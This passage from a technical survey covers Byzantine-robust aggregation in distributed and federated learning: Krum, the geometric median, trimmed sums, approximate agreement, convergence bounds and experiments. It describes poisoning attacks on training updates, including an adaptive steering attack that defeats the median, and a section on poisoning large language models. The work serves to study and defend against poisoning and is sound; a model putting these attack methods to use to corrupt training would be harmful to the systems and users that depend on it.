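Papers define Krum's score differently. Blanchard and colleagues sum the squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest other vectors, and their guarantee requires n to exceed 2f + 2. Allouah and colleagues also square the distances but use the n − f nearest vectors, including the candidate itself, as do Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning* (Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues, 2025) uses unsquared distances to the n − f − 1 nearest other vectors,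 although its review of earlier work describes Krum with squared distances.

With plain distances, a short argument limits the honest cost. Suppose that the n − f smallest distances from a point x add up to at most S. At least n − 2f of those vectors are honest, so x cannot be further than (S + OPT)/(n − 2f) from z. At most f honest vectors lie outside the group, and the distance from x to each of them is at most its distance from z plus the distance from x to z. Adding everything up gives

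H(x) ≤ (S + OPT)(n − f)/(n − 2f).

The best honest candidate has an honest cost of at most 2·OPT, so Krum's winning score is also at most 2·OPT. The vector Krum selects therefore has an honest cost of at most 3·OPT·(n − f)/(n − 2f), which is 4·OPT when two of the ten vectors are injected. Unlike Krum's winning score, the medoid's total has no upper limit.

The usual guarantee for the squared version limits the ratio of the output's squared distance from the honest average to the honest vectors' mean squared distance from that average. Allouah and colleagues prove that this ratio is at most 6(n − f)/(n − 2f), and Bareilles and colleagues lower the 6 to 5.83. For ten vectors with two injected, the improved limit is 7.8. No rule can guarantee a ratio below f/(n − 2f), which is 0.33 in this example.

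Part of this gap exists because Krum returns a single vector even when nobody attacks. *MultiKrum* averages the m vectors with the lowest scores. Practitioners generally prefer it to Krum, but it had no proof of robustness until Bareilles and colleagues gave one. With m = n − f, their limit for the same ten vectors is 4.4.

An adversary can still exploit MultiKrum by sending vectors that score slightly better than unusual honest ones. Suppose six honest vectors are at 0, two honest vectors at −1, and two injected vectors just below 1. The injected pair scores slightly better than the honest pair, so MultiKrum with m = 8 averages the six zeros and the injected pair. The result is about 0.25, whereas the honest average is −0.25.

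Krum's guarantee also weakens as dimension grows. Blanchard and colleagues' proof that its average output points broadly along the true gradient applies only if that gradient is long enough relative to the honest vectors' errors. With ten workers, two of them attackers, it must be more than six times as long as the typical distance between an honest vector and the true gradient. If each of 10,000 entries has an error of about 1, that distance is about 100, so the gradient must be longer than about 600. Workers can reduce the required length by averaging over more training examples before they report.

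### Why one paper calls Krum unbounded

Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues prove that Krum gives no bounded approximation of the honest geometric median. This is compatible with the limits above because they measure error in a different unit. They compute the geometric median of every group of n − f received vectors and find the smallest ball that contains all these medians. A rule is a *c-approximation* if the distance from its output to the honest vectors' geometric median is never more than c times the ball's radius. The ball represents the server's unavoidable uncertainty about which vectors are honest.

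In the proof, the attackers send nothing. The server receives exactly n − f vectors, all honest, so there is only one group and the ball has a radius of zero. Any output other than the exact geometric median is therefore farther from it than any multiple of the radius. For example, if three honest vectors form an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1, the geometric median is the centre, but Krum has to return one of the corners, each 0.58 units away.

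The theorem does not show that an attacker can push Krum's output arbitrarily far. Even with no attacker, the ordinary average would fail the same test whenever it differs from the median. Krum's error in the triangle is modest relative to the spread of the honest vectors, because the corner is exactly as far from the centre as a typical honest vector.

### The trimmed sum

Krum with plain distances minimises the sum of the n − f smallest distances, but considers only the received vectors as candidates. The *trimmed sum* rule minimises the same sum over all points in space, ignoring the f vectors furthest from each candidate point.

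With trimming, the adversary cannot push the minimised sum above OPT, wherever it places the injected vectors. The distances from z to the n − f honest vectors add up to OPT, so the n − f smallest distances from z add up to at most OPT, and the minimum over all points is no larger. Substituting S = OPT into the earlier bound shows that the honest cost is at most 2·OPT·(n − f)/(n − 2f).

The table applies the four rules to the earlier ring of eight honest vectors, for which OPT is 8, plus two injected vectors at (R, 0). Krum uses plain distances here.

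| Rule | Honest cost, R = 1 | Honest cost, R = 1,000 | Minimised sum, R = 1,000 | Guaranteed ceiling on honest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric median | 8.48 | 8.48 | 2,007.5 | 13.3 |
| Medoid | 10.05 | 10.05 | 2,008.1 | 18.7 |
| Krum | 10.05 | 10.05 | 10.05 | 32 |
| Trimmed sum | 9.9 | 8 | 8 | 21.3 |

The trimmed sum ignores the remote vectors completely and returns the centre of the ring. When the injected vectors are at (1, 0), however, it moves almost all the way to them, about twice as far as the geometric median does, because it keeps the three vectors at that point and discards two honest vectors on the far side. The server needs to know f to use Krum or the trimmed sum, but not to use the geometric median or the medoid.

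Finding the best centre is hard because the set of ignored vectors depends on where the centre is. For any given set of kept vectors, the best centre is their geometric median, but the number of possible sets grows exponentially. Shenmaier (2021) proves in *On the Complexity of the Geometric Median Problem with Outliers* that the problem is NP-hard when the number of dimensions is not fixed.

The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a network contains a given number of nodes with no links between them, which is already known to be NP-hard. Shenmaier turns each node into a vector so that two vectors are slightly further apart if a link joins their nodes. Each vector also has one large entry of its own, which keeps the geometric median of any selected group very close to its average. The smallest total distance for a group then rises with the number of links inside it. A server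 that could always find the group with the smallest total distance could therefore determine whether a group without links exists.

The result also rules out any method that gets within a factor of 1 + ε in time polynomial in both n and 1/ε, unless P = NP. Polynomial-time methods exist for a fixed ε, but the power of n in their running time grows as ε shrinks. Shenmaier also describes a nearly exact method for a fixed number of dimensions d. Its running time includes a factor of n^(d+1), so it is feasible in two or three dimensions but not for model updates.

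Considering only the received vectors as centres, as Krum does, takes less computation. Yi, You and colleagues do this for squared distances, where the exact trimmed problem is also NP-hard, in *Near-Optimal Resilient Aggregation Rules for Distributed Learning Using 1-Center and 1-Mean Clustering*. The best received vector has a trimmed sum of squares at most twice the minimum, and finding it takes time of order n²d. Their rule returns the average of that vector's n − f nearest neighbours, including itself. For ten vectors with two injected, the guaranteed ratio of squared distances is 2.7, compared with 7.8 for Krum. With no injected vectors, the rule returns the ordinary average.

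A server can first reduce a large collection of vectors to a *coreset*, a small weighted subset whose trimmed sum is within a factor of 1 ± ε of the original at every possible centre. In earlier constructions, the coreset's size grew with the number of ignored vectors. *Coreset for Robust Geometric Median* (Fang, Huang and Yang, 2025) removes this dependence when n is at least 4f. Ignoring logarithmic factors, its coreset has a size of order ε⁻² times the smaller of ε⁻² and d, and takes time of order nd to build. On a census data set, a coreset of 1,000 vectors gave an error of 0.012, while an earlier method needed 2,300 vectors for a slightly larger error.

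The coreset lets an approximate method run on fewer vectors, though the trimmed problem is still hard. With ε = 0.1 in many dimensions, the size formula gives about 10,000 vectors, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. A coreset of that size could help with a million text embeddings, but not with updates from only 100 workers.

### Several centres

If honest sources fall into distinct groups, a server may want one centre for each group. The *k-median* problem is to find k centres that minimise the sum of the distances from each vector to its nearest centre. When k is two or more, one of the centres can end up serving only a single remote vector.

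Suppose that five honest vectors are at 0, three are at 100 and one is at 101. With two centres, the smallest sum of distances from these vectors to their nearest centres is 1, with the centres at 0 and 100. An adversary then adds one vector at R. If the centres stay in place, the total becomes R − 99. If the server instead puts one centre at R and assigns all nine honest vectors to the other at 0, the total is 401. Once R exceeds 500, the second choice gives the smaller total, so the two honest clusters share one centre and the sum of distances for the honest vectors rises from 1 to 401.

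The total stays at 401 however large R becomes, because the injected vector coincides with its own centre and adds no distance. But the factor by which the honest vectors' sum of distances rises depends on the gap between the honest clusters. If the gap is L instead of 100, the factor is 4L + 1, and the adversary needs R to exceed 5L. Therefore, no fixed factor bounds this increase for all data sets.

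With a single centre, by contrast, the total has no limit, but the honest cost can rise only by a bounded factor. *MAC Advice for Facility Location Mechanism Design* (2024) gives a bound of 1 + 4δ/(1 − 2δ) on the factor for the original points when an adversary alters a share δ of them, with δ below one half.

The total is bounded here because the adversary injects only one vector. If it injects at least k vectors, it can place them far from the honest vectors and from one another. The k centres then cannot be close to all the injected vectors and the honest ones too, so the total can again grow without limit.

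Trimming can protect the honest clusters. If the server ignores the largest distance in the example, it can leave the centres at 0 and 100 and discard the vector at R. But it could also discard an honest cluster of f or fewer vectors, because it cannot distinguish that cluster from a group of injected vectors. For their trimmed k-median coreset, Fang and colleagues assume that every cluster of retained vectors is at least four times as large as the number of ignored vectors, and that no retained vector is much further from its centre than average. Building the coreset takes time of order nkd, and the server must still find good centres afterwards. The approximation scheme Shenmaier describes also handles several centres, but the power of n in its running time grows roughly in proportion to k.

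### Agreement without a server

Without a central server, participants send their vectors to one another, and each computes its own result. An attacker can send its vector to some participants and not to others, so two honest participants may start from different sets of vectors. Exact agreement can take f + 1 rounds of communication. Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues therefore study *approximate agreement*, where the honest participants' outputs must be within a small distance of one another. They also require each output to approximate the geometric median of the honest vectors, with the error measured in radii of the same ball of possible medians.

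One standard method keeps every participant in the *safe area*, the region common to the convex hulls of all groups of n − f vectors. Any point there lies in the honest vectors' hull, but it can be far from their median. Consider nine honest and two injected vectors in four dimensions. One honest vector and both injected vectors are at the origin. The other eight honest vectors form four pairs near a point at distance x from the origin, each pair shifted slightly along a different axis. Leaving out any one pair gives the hull of the origin and the other three pairs. These hulls share only the origin, so the method returns it. Yet every group of nine vectors has at least six near the distant point, so its median is there too. The possible medians are almost identical, but the output is about x away from them. The ratio of this distance to the spread of the possible medians grows without limit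 as the pairs move closer together. The method also needs f to be below n/(d + 1), like every rule that guarantees convex validity.

In another method, each participant finds the n − f received vectors with the smallest diameter, meaning the smallest maximum distance between any two of them. The participant then adopts their geometric median and sends it in the next round. This process may never converge. Suppose that four honest participants hold the vector A and four hold B. One attacker sends A to the first four only, and another sends B to the other four only. Each participant in the first group then receives five copies of A and four of B. Every group of eight contains both vectors and has the same diameter, so the participant may choose five copies of A and three of B, whose median is A. The second group stays at B for the same reason, and the attackers can repeat this in every round.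 This problem does not arise with a server, because only one output is needed. That output is at most two radii from the honest median.

Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues propose a *hyperbox* algorithm instead, for f below n/3. In each round, a participant that has received k vectors does the following:

1. In each coordinate, it discards the k − (n − f) smallest and largest values. The remaining ranges form a box that lies within the range of the honest values.
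2. It computes the geometric median of every group of n − f received vectors and finds the smallest box, with sides parallel to the axes, that contains all these medians.
3. It moves to the midpoint of the region where the two boxes overlap and sends this point to the others.

They prove that the two boxes always overlap and that the honest participants' largest disagreement in any coordinate at least halves in each round. If it starts at 1,000, it falls below 1 within ten rounds.

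The output is at most 2√d radii from the honest median. Both points lie in the box of possible medians, and no side of the box is longer than the greatest distance between two possible medians. That distance is at most two radii, so the box's diagonal is at most 2√d radii. In 10,000 dimensions, this bound is 200 radii. The algorithm also requires a lot of computation, since a participant that receives ten vectors with f = 2 must compute 45 geometric medians in every round.

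## What error a trained model can still be guaranteed

Training repeats the aggregation step hundreds or thousands of times, so a limit on the error in one round does not by itself limit the error of the final model. Whether the errors build up depends on the shape of the loss, the measure of the model's mistakes that training reduces. The error that remains at the end depends mostly on how much the honest sources differ from one another.

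### Gradient descent with hostile machines

Chen and colleagues prove a guarantee for machines that all draw their data from the same distribution. In their setting, the machines share N training examples equally, and up to q of them are hostile in any round. The server steps against the geometric median of k batch averages. It is looking for w*, the parameter vector with the lowest expected loss on new data. The theorem has three main assumptions:

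- The expected loss curves upwards in every direction at a rate of at least λ, and its gradient changes by at most M per unit of distance.
- The gradients of single examples have tails no heavier than an exponential distribution's, and they change smoothly with the parameters.
- There are slightly more than two batches for every hostile machine, and each batch holds at least a constant times d log(N/k) examples, where d is the number of parameters.

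A neural network's loss generally does not meet the first condition, and a network with more parameters than training examples cannot meet the last.

The proof follows the distance D between the current model and w*.

1. With the exact gradient and a step size η of λ/(2M²), each step would multiply D by at most c = √(1 − λ²/(4M²)), which is less than 1.
2. With high probability, most batches have an accurate average gradient even after the hostile machines have spoiled q of them. The geometric median of the batch averages then misses the true gradient by at most a + bD, where a and b shrink as the batches grow.
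3. This error moves the model by at most η(a + bD), so the new distance is at most (c + ηb)D + ηa.
4. If c + ηb equals 1 − ρ for some positive ρ, each step also shrinks the errors that earlier steps left behind. The leftovers form a geometric series that adds up to at most ηa/ρ.

After t rounds, the distance is therefore at most (1 − ρ)ᵗ times the starting distance, plus ηa/ρ.

In linear regression with standardised inputs, for example, λ and M are both 1, the step size is one half, and an exact step halves the distance to w*. Suppose the aggregated gradient is off by up to 0.2 in every round, always in the worst direction. A model that starts 10 units from w* is within 5.1 units of it after one round, 0.51 after five and 0.21 after ten. The latest error contributes at most 0.1 to the distance, the one before it at most 0.05, and so on, so the distance settles within 0.2.

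Step 2 is the difficult part of the proof. The hostile machines know all the training data and choose their messages accordingly, so after the first round the current model depends on the data in ways that nobody can specify. A statement about the gradient at one fixed model would no longer apply, and Chen and colleagues therefore prove that the batch averages are accurate at every possible model at once.

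The error a is of order √(dk/N), and k must grow with q, so the final error is of order √(dq/N). The server reaches this error in about log N rounds. If no machine is hostile, one batch is enough and the error is of order √(d/N), which no method can improve by more than a constant factor. Hostile machines therefore increase the error by at most a factor of about √q. Chen and colleagues suspected that a better method could avoid this factor, and the spectral filtering of Su and Xu later removed most of it.

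For a fixed number of hostile machines, the error shrinks to zero as the data grow. If hostile machines are a fixed share of the total, however, √(dq/N) shrinks only when each machine holds more data. For example, if a tenth of the machines are hostile and each machine holds 100,000 examples, √(dq/N) is 0.1 for 10,000 parameters, whether there are a hundred machines or ten thousand.

### A coefficient for comparing rules

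Devices in federated learning rarely draw their data from one distribution. Allouah and colleagues therefore compare the aggregation error with the actual differences between the honest vectors. An aggregation rule is *(f, κ)-robust* if, for any n vectors and any n − f of them taken as the honest ones,

‖output − v̄‖² ≤ κ × V,

where v̄ is the average of the honest vectors and V is their variance, the mean of ‖vᵢ − v̄‖² over them. The number κ is the rule's robustness coefficient. It is the same ratio as in the guarantees for Krum and MultiKrum.

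The geometric median's coefficient follows from the triangle-inequality argument for its position. With v̄ as the reference point, that argument limits the distance from the median to v̄ to 2/(n − 2f) times the sum of the honest distances from v̄. This equals 2(n − f)/(n − 2f) times their mean. The mean of a set of distances is never larger than the square root of their mean square, which is √V here. Squaring gives

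κ = 4((n − f)/(n − 2f))² = 4(1 + f/(n − 2f))².

For ten vectors with two injected, κ is 7.1, so the median lies within 2.67√V of the honest average.

No rule can have a coefficient below f/(n − 2f), or 0.33 here. Suppose eight vectors are at 0 and two are at 1. If the eight are the honest ones, their variance is zero, so the rule has to return 0. But the honest vectors could instead be the two at 1 and six of those at 0, with an average of 0.25 and a variance of 0.1875. The rule still returns 0 because its inputs are the same, so its squared error is 0.0625, a third of the variance.

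As f/n shrinks to zero, this lower limit also goes to zero, but the median's coefficient only falls to 4. Part of that gap comes from the proof. With no injected vectors, the true coefficient is 1, because the mean and the median of any data are never more than √V apart. The rest of the gap comes from the median itself. In the earlier example of 1,000 honest vectors split evenly between −1 and 1, a single injected vector at 1 moved the median one unit from the honest average, making the squared error equal to the honest variance. Allouah and colleagues use this construction to prove that the coefficients of the geometric median, the coordinate-wise median and Krum are at least 1/3 whenever at least one participant is hostile.

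### Nearest-neighbour mixing

Allouah and colleagues propose *nearest-neighbour mixing* as a remedy. It replaces each received vector with the average of its n − f nearest neighbours, including itself. The server then applies the geometric median or another rule to the mixed vectors. In the example with 1,001 vectors, each vector at 1 has 501 neighbours at 1 and 499 at −1 among its nearest 1,000, so it becomes 0.002. Each vector at −1 has 500 neighbours at 1 and 500 at −1, so it becomes 0. The median of the mixed vectors is 0.002 instead of 1.

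The general proof has four steps.

1. Take an honest vector vᵢ. Its n − f nearest neighbours and the n − f honest vectors are groups of equal size, and at most f members of one group are missing from the other.
2. A hostile vector can enter the neighbourhood only if it is at least as close to vᵢ as the honest vector it displaces. The squared distance between the two groups' averages is therefore at most 4f/(n − f) times the mean squared distance from vᵢ to the honest vectors.
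3. Averaged over all honest vᵢ, that mean squared distance is twice the honest variance V. The mixed versions of the honest vectors therefore have a mean squared distance from v̄ of at most 8fV/(n − f).
4. This limit covers both the spread of the mixed vectors and any drift of their average away from v̄. A rule with coefficient κ increases it by a factor of at most κ + 1.

The combined coefficient is 8f(κ + 1)/(n − f). Like the lower limit, it goes to zero as f/n goes to zero. The table compares the guaranteed coefficients, including the one for the coordinate-wise trimmed mean.

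| Injected share | Lower limit for any rule | Trimmed mean | Geometric median | Geometric median after mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.06 | 4.1 | 0.41 |
| 5% | 0.06 | 0.35 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| 10% | 0.13 | 0.84 | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| 20% | 0.33 | 2.7 | 7.1 | 16.2 |
| 40% | 2 | 36 | 36 | 197 |

Mixing lowers the median's proven error coefficient when less than about 9 per cent of the vectors are injected, and raises it above that share. The coefficients are upper limits, so mixing may not harm the median at 20 per cent, but the theory gives no reason to use it there. The trimmed mean has the smallest coefficient at 20 per cent and below without any mixing, and it takes less computation, because mixing needs the distance between every pair of vectors.

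Averaging the vectors in random groups, known as *bucketing*, also reduces the honest variance, but only in expectation over the random draws. If every group in a round contains identical vectors, the variance does not fall. One hostile vector can also corrupt its whole group's average, whereas mixing does not increase the number of vectors the adversary controls.

### From one round to a whole training run

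The coefficient κ leads directly to a guarantee for the trained model, even when the loss has many valleys. Let ℓ be the average loss of the honest workers and g its gradient. Suppose that g changes by at most M per unit of distance and that the variance of the honest workers' gradients never exceeds G². The number G measures their heterogeneity. If the server takes a step of size 1/M against an aggregated gradient R, the loss satisfies

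ℓ(new) ≤ ℓ(old) − ‖g‖²/(2M) + ‖R − g‖²/(2M).

The exact gradient would lower the loss by at least ‖g‖²/(2M), and the aggregation error can undo some or all of this. For a (f, κ)-robust rule the squared error is at most κG². Since the loss cannot fall below its minimum ℓ*, adding up T rounds gives

average of ‖g‖² over the rounds ≤ κG² + 2M(ℓ(start) − ℓ*)/T.

Longer training shrinks the last term to zero and leaves κG², the error floor. Allouah and colleagues prove a bound of the same form, with larger constants, for the model at which the aggregated gradient was smallest. The server must choose the model by its aggregated gradient because it cannot compute g without knowing who is honest.

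If all honest workers have the same gradients, G is zero and the floor disappears even for a rule with a large κ. Otherwise, with the median and two hostile workers out of ten, the guarantee allows an honest gradient of length up to 2.67G, however long training runs. The theorem bounds only the gradient, and a short gradient means that the model is near a level point of the loss, which need not be the lowest one.

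### Why different data leave an error floor

Some of this error floor is unavoidable. Consider ten workers who train a model with a single parameter w, where each worker's loss is ½(w − c)², which is smallest at w = c. The value of c is −1 for two workers, 0 for six and 1 for two. Two of the ten are hostile, but they follow the protocol exactly, so they behave just like honest workers.

If the workers at −1 are the hostile ones, the best model for the other eight is 0.25. If the hostile ones are at 1, it is −0.25. The server receives the same ten gradients in both cases, in every round, so it ends with the same model. That model is at least 0.25 away from the right answer in one of the two cases. The honest variance is 0.1875 either way, so the squared error is at least a third of G². With f hostile workers out of n, the same construction gives a floor of

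f/(n − 2f) × G².

Neither more rounds nor more data per worker can lower this floor, because the workers' objectives differ. Allouah and colleagues cite a more general result from earlier work, which puts the floor at order (f/n)G² for every learning algorithm. Mixing lowers the geometric median's floor to this order.

With these ten workers, the median settles at 0, which is the best possible result. It does much worse when the honest workers split evenly. If the workers' preferred values are the 1,001 vectors of the earlier example, gradient descent with the median ends at 1, while the honest optimum is 0. By the formula, the unavoidable error is about 0.03, so nearly all of the median's error comes from the choice of rule.

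### Rare data and a lower breakdown point

The limit G² on the honest variance must hold at every model the server might visit, and this fails even for linear regression when workers' inputs differ. A weaker condition allows the honest gradients to differ more where their average is long:

variance of the honest gradients ≤ G² + B²‖g‖².

*Robust Distributed Learning* (2023), by Allouah, Guerraoui and co-authors, shows that the breakdown point falls from one half to 1/(2 + B²) under this condition.

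A small change to the ten-worker example shows why. Suppose the six workers in the middle have no preference, so their gradients are always zero. Two workers prefer z and two prefer −z. If the two at −z are hostile, the honest average gradient at w is (w − z)/4. The variance of the honest gradients is three times the square of this average, so the condition holds with G = 0 and B² = 3. By symmetry, it also holds with the same constants if the two at z are hostile. The server cannot tell these cases apart, and z can be as large as the adversary likes, so no algorithm can guarantee any finite error. The hostile share is two in ten, which equals 1/(2 + B²).

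In practice this could happen with a rare word or a rare disease. If only two of the eight honest devices have any data about it, the other six don't help, and two hostile devices can have as much influence as those two over how the model handles it.

Below the breakdown point, the earlier proof still works if κB² is less than 1, and the floor becomes

κG²/(1 − κB²).

For a rule with the smallest possible coefficient, f/(n − 2f), this equals fG²/(n − (2 + B²)f). A version of the example in which the gradients level off far from z and −z shows that no algorithm can do better. The geometric median's proven guarantee is much weaker. With two hostile workers out of ten, its proven coefficient of 7.1 gives a guarantee only if B² is below 0.14, whereas the problem becomes impossible only when B² reaches 3.

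### The case against large models

El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, apply the same kind of argument to language models and recommendation systems. They assume each user contributes a vector that can lie anywhere in a ball of radius Δ. Two equally plausible honest groups can then have averages 2fΔ/(n − f) apart, so no rule can guarantee an error below fΔ/(n − f).

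They illustrate this with a model of 10¹² parameters and one malicious user in every thousand. If Δ grows like the square root of the number of parameters, Δ is a million here, and no guarantee can put the squared error below a million. They conclude that securing such models requires a large loss of accuracy, and they ask regulators to treat large models as non-compliant with the law until their developers show otherwise.

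A squared error of a million is a distance of 1,000, or 0.1 per cent of the radius. Spread over 10¹² parameters, it is about 0.001 per parameter, in vectors whose typical entry is about 1. As a fraction of Δ, the error doesn't depend on the number of parameters. The error could still be serious, because the average of a million unrelated vectors of length one million has a length of only about 1,000, and the error could cancel that average.

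The step from averages to trained models is also weaker than the theorem. An algorithm that solved every learning problem robustly would have to solve least squares, where the answer is an average, so no algorithm is safe on every problem. Training a particular language model could still be easier than estimating an average, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues claim only that this is unlikely. The theorem also assumes that malicious users can send any vector, while most people who contribute to a language model can only supply text. To extend the result to text, they rely on a proof that poisoned data can do as much harm as false gradients, which holds under convexity and other assumptions that large networks don't meet.

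They accept that training is much safer when users' data are alike and each user has plenty of it, and they argue that language data are the opposite. Their own emphasis on memorisation complicates this. If a large model can fit every honest user's data perfectly, all the honest gradients are zero where it does so. G can then be zero, and the floor κG²/(1 − κB²) disappears. But B can still be large. If h honest users have gradients of equal length at right angles to one another, B² is h − 1 and the breakdown point is 1/(h + 1), so a single attacker is enough to remove every guarantee. Real users are somewhere between these two cases, and the worst-case theorem does not determine where.

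All of these guarantees measure error relative to the honest average, whatever that average contains. El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that many authentic users write hate speech or repeat misinformation, so a model could match the honest average exactly and still behave badly.

### Small errors in the same direction

Even when the honest workers have the same data distribution, an adversary can send errors that look like sampling noise. Workers usually compute each gradient on a small random sample of their data, so honest gradients vary from round to round. These random errors partly cancel, but an adversary can push in the same direction every round. Over 1,000 rounds, random errors of size 0.1 typically add up to about 3, while a constant bias of 0.1 adds up to 100. In linear regression, each step shrinks the earlier errors, so the total stays bounded. If the loss is nearly flat in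 some direction, errors in that direction hardly shrink and can keep accumulating.

If σ² is the variance of this sampling noise, the squared aggregation error in a single round can be as large as κ(G² + σ²) on average. Better aggregation within the round cannot solve this, because a vector that differs from the others by less than the usual noise looks normal. Rules that ignore the order of the vectors cannot recognise a worker from one round to the next. Such rules cannot guarantee convergence without additional structure, a result that Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness*, credit to Karimireddy, He and Jaggi's *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2021).

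*Momentum* supplies some of that memory. Each worker sends a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one:

new average = β × old average + (1 − β) × latest gradient.

A running average with β = 0.9 reduces the standard deviation of independent noise to 23 per cent of its original size, and one with β = 0.99 reduces it to 7 per cent. The honest vectors move closer together, and the aggregation error, which is at most √κ times their spread, falls with them. Averaging does not reduce the bias of a worker that pushes the same way every round, so that bias stands out more. But the running average includes gradients from earlier models. With β = 0.99, it covers about 100 rounds, so the server has to take smaller steps.

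Allouah and colleagues prove that, with a suitable β and step size, the expected squared gradient is at most 36κG² plus terms that go to zero as training continues. Those vanishing terms include every term with σ, so momentum removes the part of the floor due to sampling noise. The part due to heterogeneity remains because each device's running average settles on its own gradient rather than the overall gradient.

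The analysis also assumes that the same workers stay honest throughout, whereas Chen and colleagues let the set of hostile workers change in every round. If an attacker takes over a worker for one round and alters its stored average of past gradients, the worker keeps sending part of the false gradient after it recovers. Momentum is also hard to use with phones that take part only once or twice, since they have no history to average.

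*Variance reduction* removes sampling noise in another way. In SAGA, a worker stores the most recent gradient for each of its training examples. When it picks an example, it sends the new gradient, minus the stored one for that example, plus the average of all its stored gradients. Suppose a worker has two examples with gradients w − 1 and w + 1, so its full gradient at w = 0 is 0. A plain sample gives −1 or 1. If the stored gradients come from w = 0.1, they are −0.9 and 1.1, with an average of 0.1. For the first example the worker then sends −1 + 0.9 + 0.1 = 0, which matches the full gradient. With other losses some noise remains, but it fades as the model settles and the stored gradients get closer to the current ones.

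Byrd-SAGA (Wu, Ling and colleagues, 2020) combines this correction with the geometric median. Storing a gradient for each of 1,000 examples, with a million parameters, requires a billion numbers on each device, although simple models need far fewer. Like momentum, variance reduction does not change the differences between workers' data.

### Losses that steepen quickly

Most of these theorems assume that the gradient changes at a limited rate everywhere, which is not true of losses such as w⁴. At w = 10 the gradient is 4,000, so a step of gradient descent with step size 0.01 moves w to −30. The next step moves it to 1,050, and later steps take it even further from the minimum at 0. Bolatov and colleagues analyse a weaker condition, which lets the gradient change faster where it is larger, at a rate of up to L₀ + L₁‖g‖. Here ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient, and L₀ and L₁ are constants.

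Their method combines worker momentum with a robust rule and gives every step a fixed length, so the server uses only the direction of the aggregated vector. A hostile worker can still influence that direction, but neither it nor a steep part of the loss can cause a huge step. After K rounds, the smallest expected gradient norm is at most a term of order K^(−1/4) plus a floor of 4κ′ζ, where ζ² bounds the variance of the honest gradients, as G² did before. The coefficient κ′ differs from the κ of Allouah and colleagues because it compares plain distances instead of squared ones. For the geometric median with two hostile workers out of ten, the triangle-inequality argument gives a κ′ of 2.67 and therefore a floor of 10.7ζ.

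This rate is slow, since making the vanishing term ten times smaller takes up to 10,000 times as many rounds. The theorem also requires the server to set the step length and the momentum in advance, based on the total number of rounds, and β must approach 1 as that number grows. In their experiments, Bolatov and colleagues instead kept β at 0.9 and shortened the steps during training, which the theorem does not cover.

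## What experiments with poisoned updates and data have found

The guarantees for the geometric median hold whatever vectors a minority of participants sends. An experiment tests only the attacks its designers chose, but it can be run on neural networks, which violate many of the theorems' assumptions.

### Nine rules on unevenly divided images

In *SpectralKrum*, Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2025) compare nine aggregation rules on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes. They divide the images among 100 clients so unevenly that some clients have only a few of the classes. The clients train a small network with about 10,000 parameters. Ten clients take part in each round, two of them hostile. The table gives the accuracy, averaged over all training rounds, for six of the rules.

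| Attack | Geometric median | Trimmed mean | MultiKrum | DnC-PMF | SpectralKrum | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 55.2% | 51.7% | 51.6% | 44.5% | 26.8% |
| Label flip | 57.1% | 55.8% | 50.4% | 50.5% | 39.0% | 27.3% |
| Min-max | 56.4% | 51.8% | 50.8% | 50.9% | 48.7% | 26.4% |
| Buffer drift | 54.7% | 53.2% | 47.5% | 49.8% | 47.5% | 27.4% |
| Sign flip | 52.1% | 49.1% | 50.9% | 50.9% | 49.7% | 26.4% |
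| Adaptive steer | 39.6% | 45.2% | 51.0% | 51.1% | 49.7% | 26.4% |

DnC-PMF and SpectralKrum both look for updates that do not fit the main directions in which updates vary. SpectralKrum estimates those directions from earlier rounds and applies Krum in the subspace they span.

In the label-flip attack, hostile clients train normally on images with the wrong labels. In the sign-flip attack, they reverse the sign of their updates. The min-max attack takes the average of the honest updates and subtracts a multiple of their spread, so the result stays within the normal range. Buffer drift adds a small push to an honest update and slowly increases that push each round.

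The geometric median has the highest accuracy in every row except the last, where it loses 18 points and falls to sixth of the nine rules. In the last row's attack, the adversary works out the main directions of past updates from the models the server broadcasts. It then chooses a harmful direction, such as the reverse of the average honest update. It keeps the part along the main directions and scales the rest to a length normal for honest training.

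Tripathi and colleagues do not explain why this attack works so well against the median. One likely reason is that the two hostile clients can send updates that point in the same direction, while updates from honest clients with very different images point in many directions and partly cancel. Under the sign-flip attack, each hostile client reverses its own update, so the two hostile updates may point in different directions.

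Some of the smaller differences in the table are probably due to chance. SpectralKrum scores 5 points higher under the sign-flip attack than under no attack, and hostile clients are unlikely to have helped it. The median leads the trimmed mean by less than 5 points, so that gap may also be chance. Under adaptive steering, the median trails MultiKrum and DnC-PMF by more than 11 points, which is harder to attribute to chance. The comparison leaves out plain averaging, so it does not show how much damage the attacks would have done to an undefended system.

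The median took 76 milliseconds per round, compared with 8 for MultiKrum and 1,312 for SpectralKrum.

### Ten clients, with and without a server

Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues test the sign-flip attack with ten clients, one or two of them hostile. Most of their experiments use MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. They compare Krum and MultiKrum with two methods from their work on agreement: the hyperbox algorithm and the minimum-diameter method, which uses the most tightly packed group of n − f vectors. Both methods have a version based on averages and another based on geometric medians.

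When a server combined the updates and one client was hostile, all four versions exceeded 91 per cent accuracy if the digits were divided evenly or slightly unevenly among clients. Krum and MultiKrum also did well under those divisions, but neither exceeded 50 per cent when each client had at most two of the ten digits. Krum returns a single client's update, which in this case reflects at most two digits, and MultiKrum averaged only three updates.

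With two hostile clients and the same extreme division, the methods differed more in accuracy. Krum reached 30 per cent and MultiKrum 39 per cent. The hyperbox method reached 57 per cent with either averages or medians. The minimum-diameter method failed to converge with averages. With medians, it had the best accuracy of all, although it was unstable.

The median versions had a clearer advantage without a server. On mildly uneven data with one hostile client, neither average version converged, while the median versions reached 77.8 per cent (minimum-diameter) and 78.8 per cent (hyperbox). With two hostile clients, the minimum-diameter version reached 65 per cent but was again unstable, and the hyperbox version reached 62 per cent. Every method failed when each client had data for only two digits. These results contradict the claim in the paper's introduction that the hyperbox median exceeds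 78 per cent in all settings.

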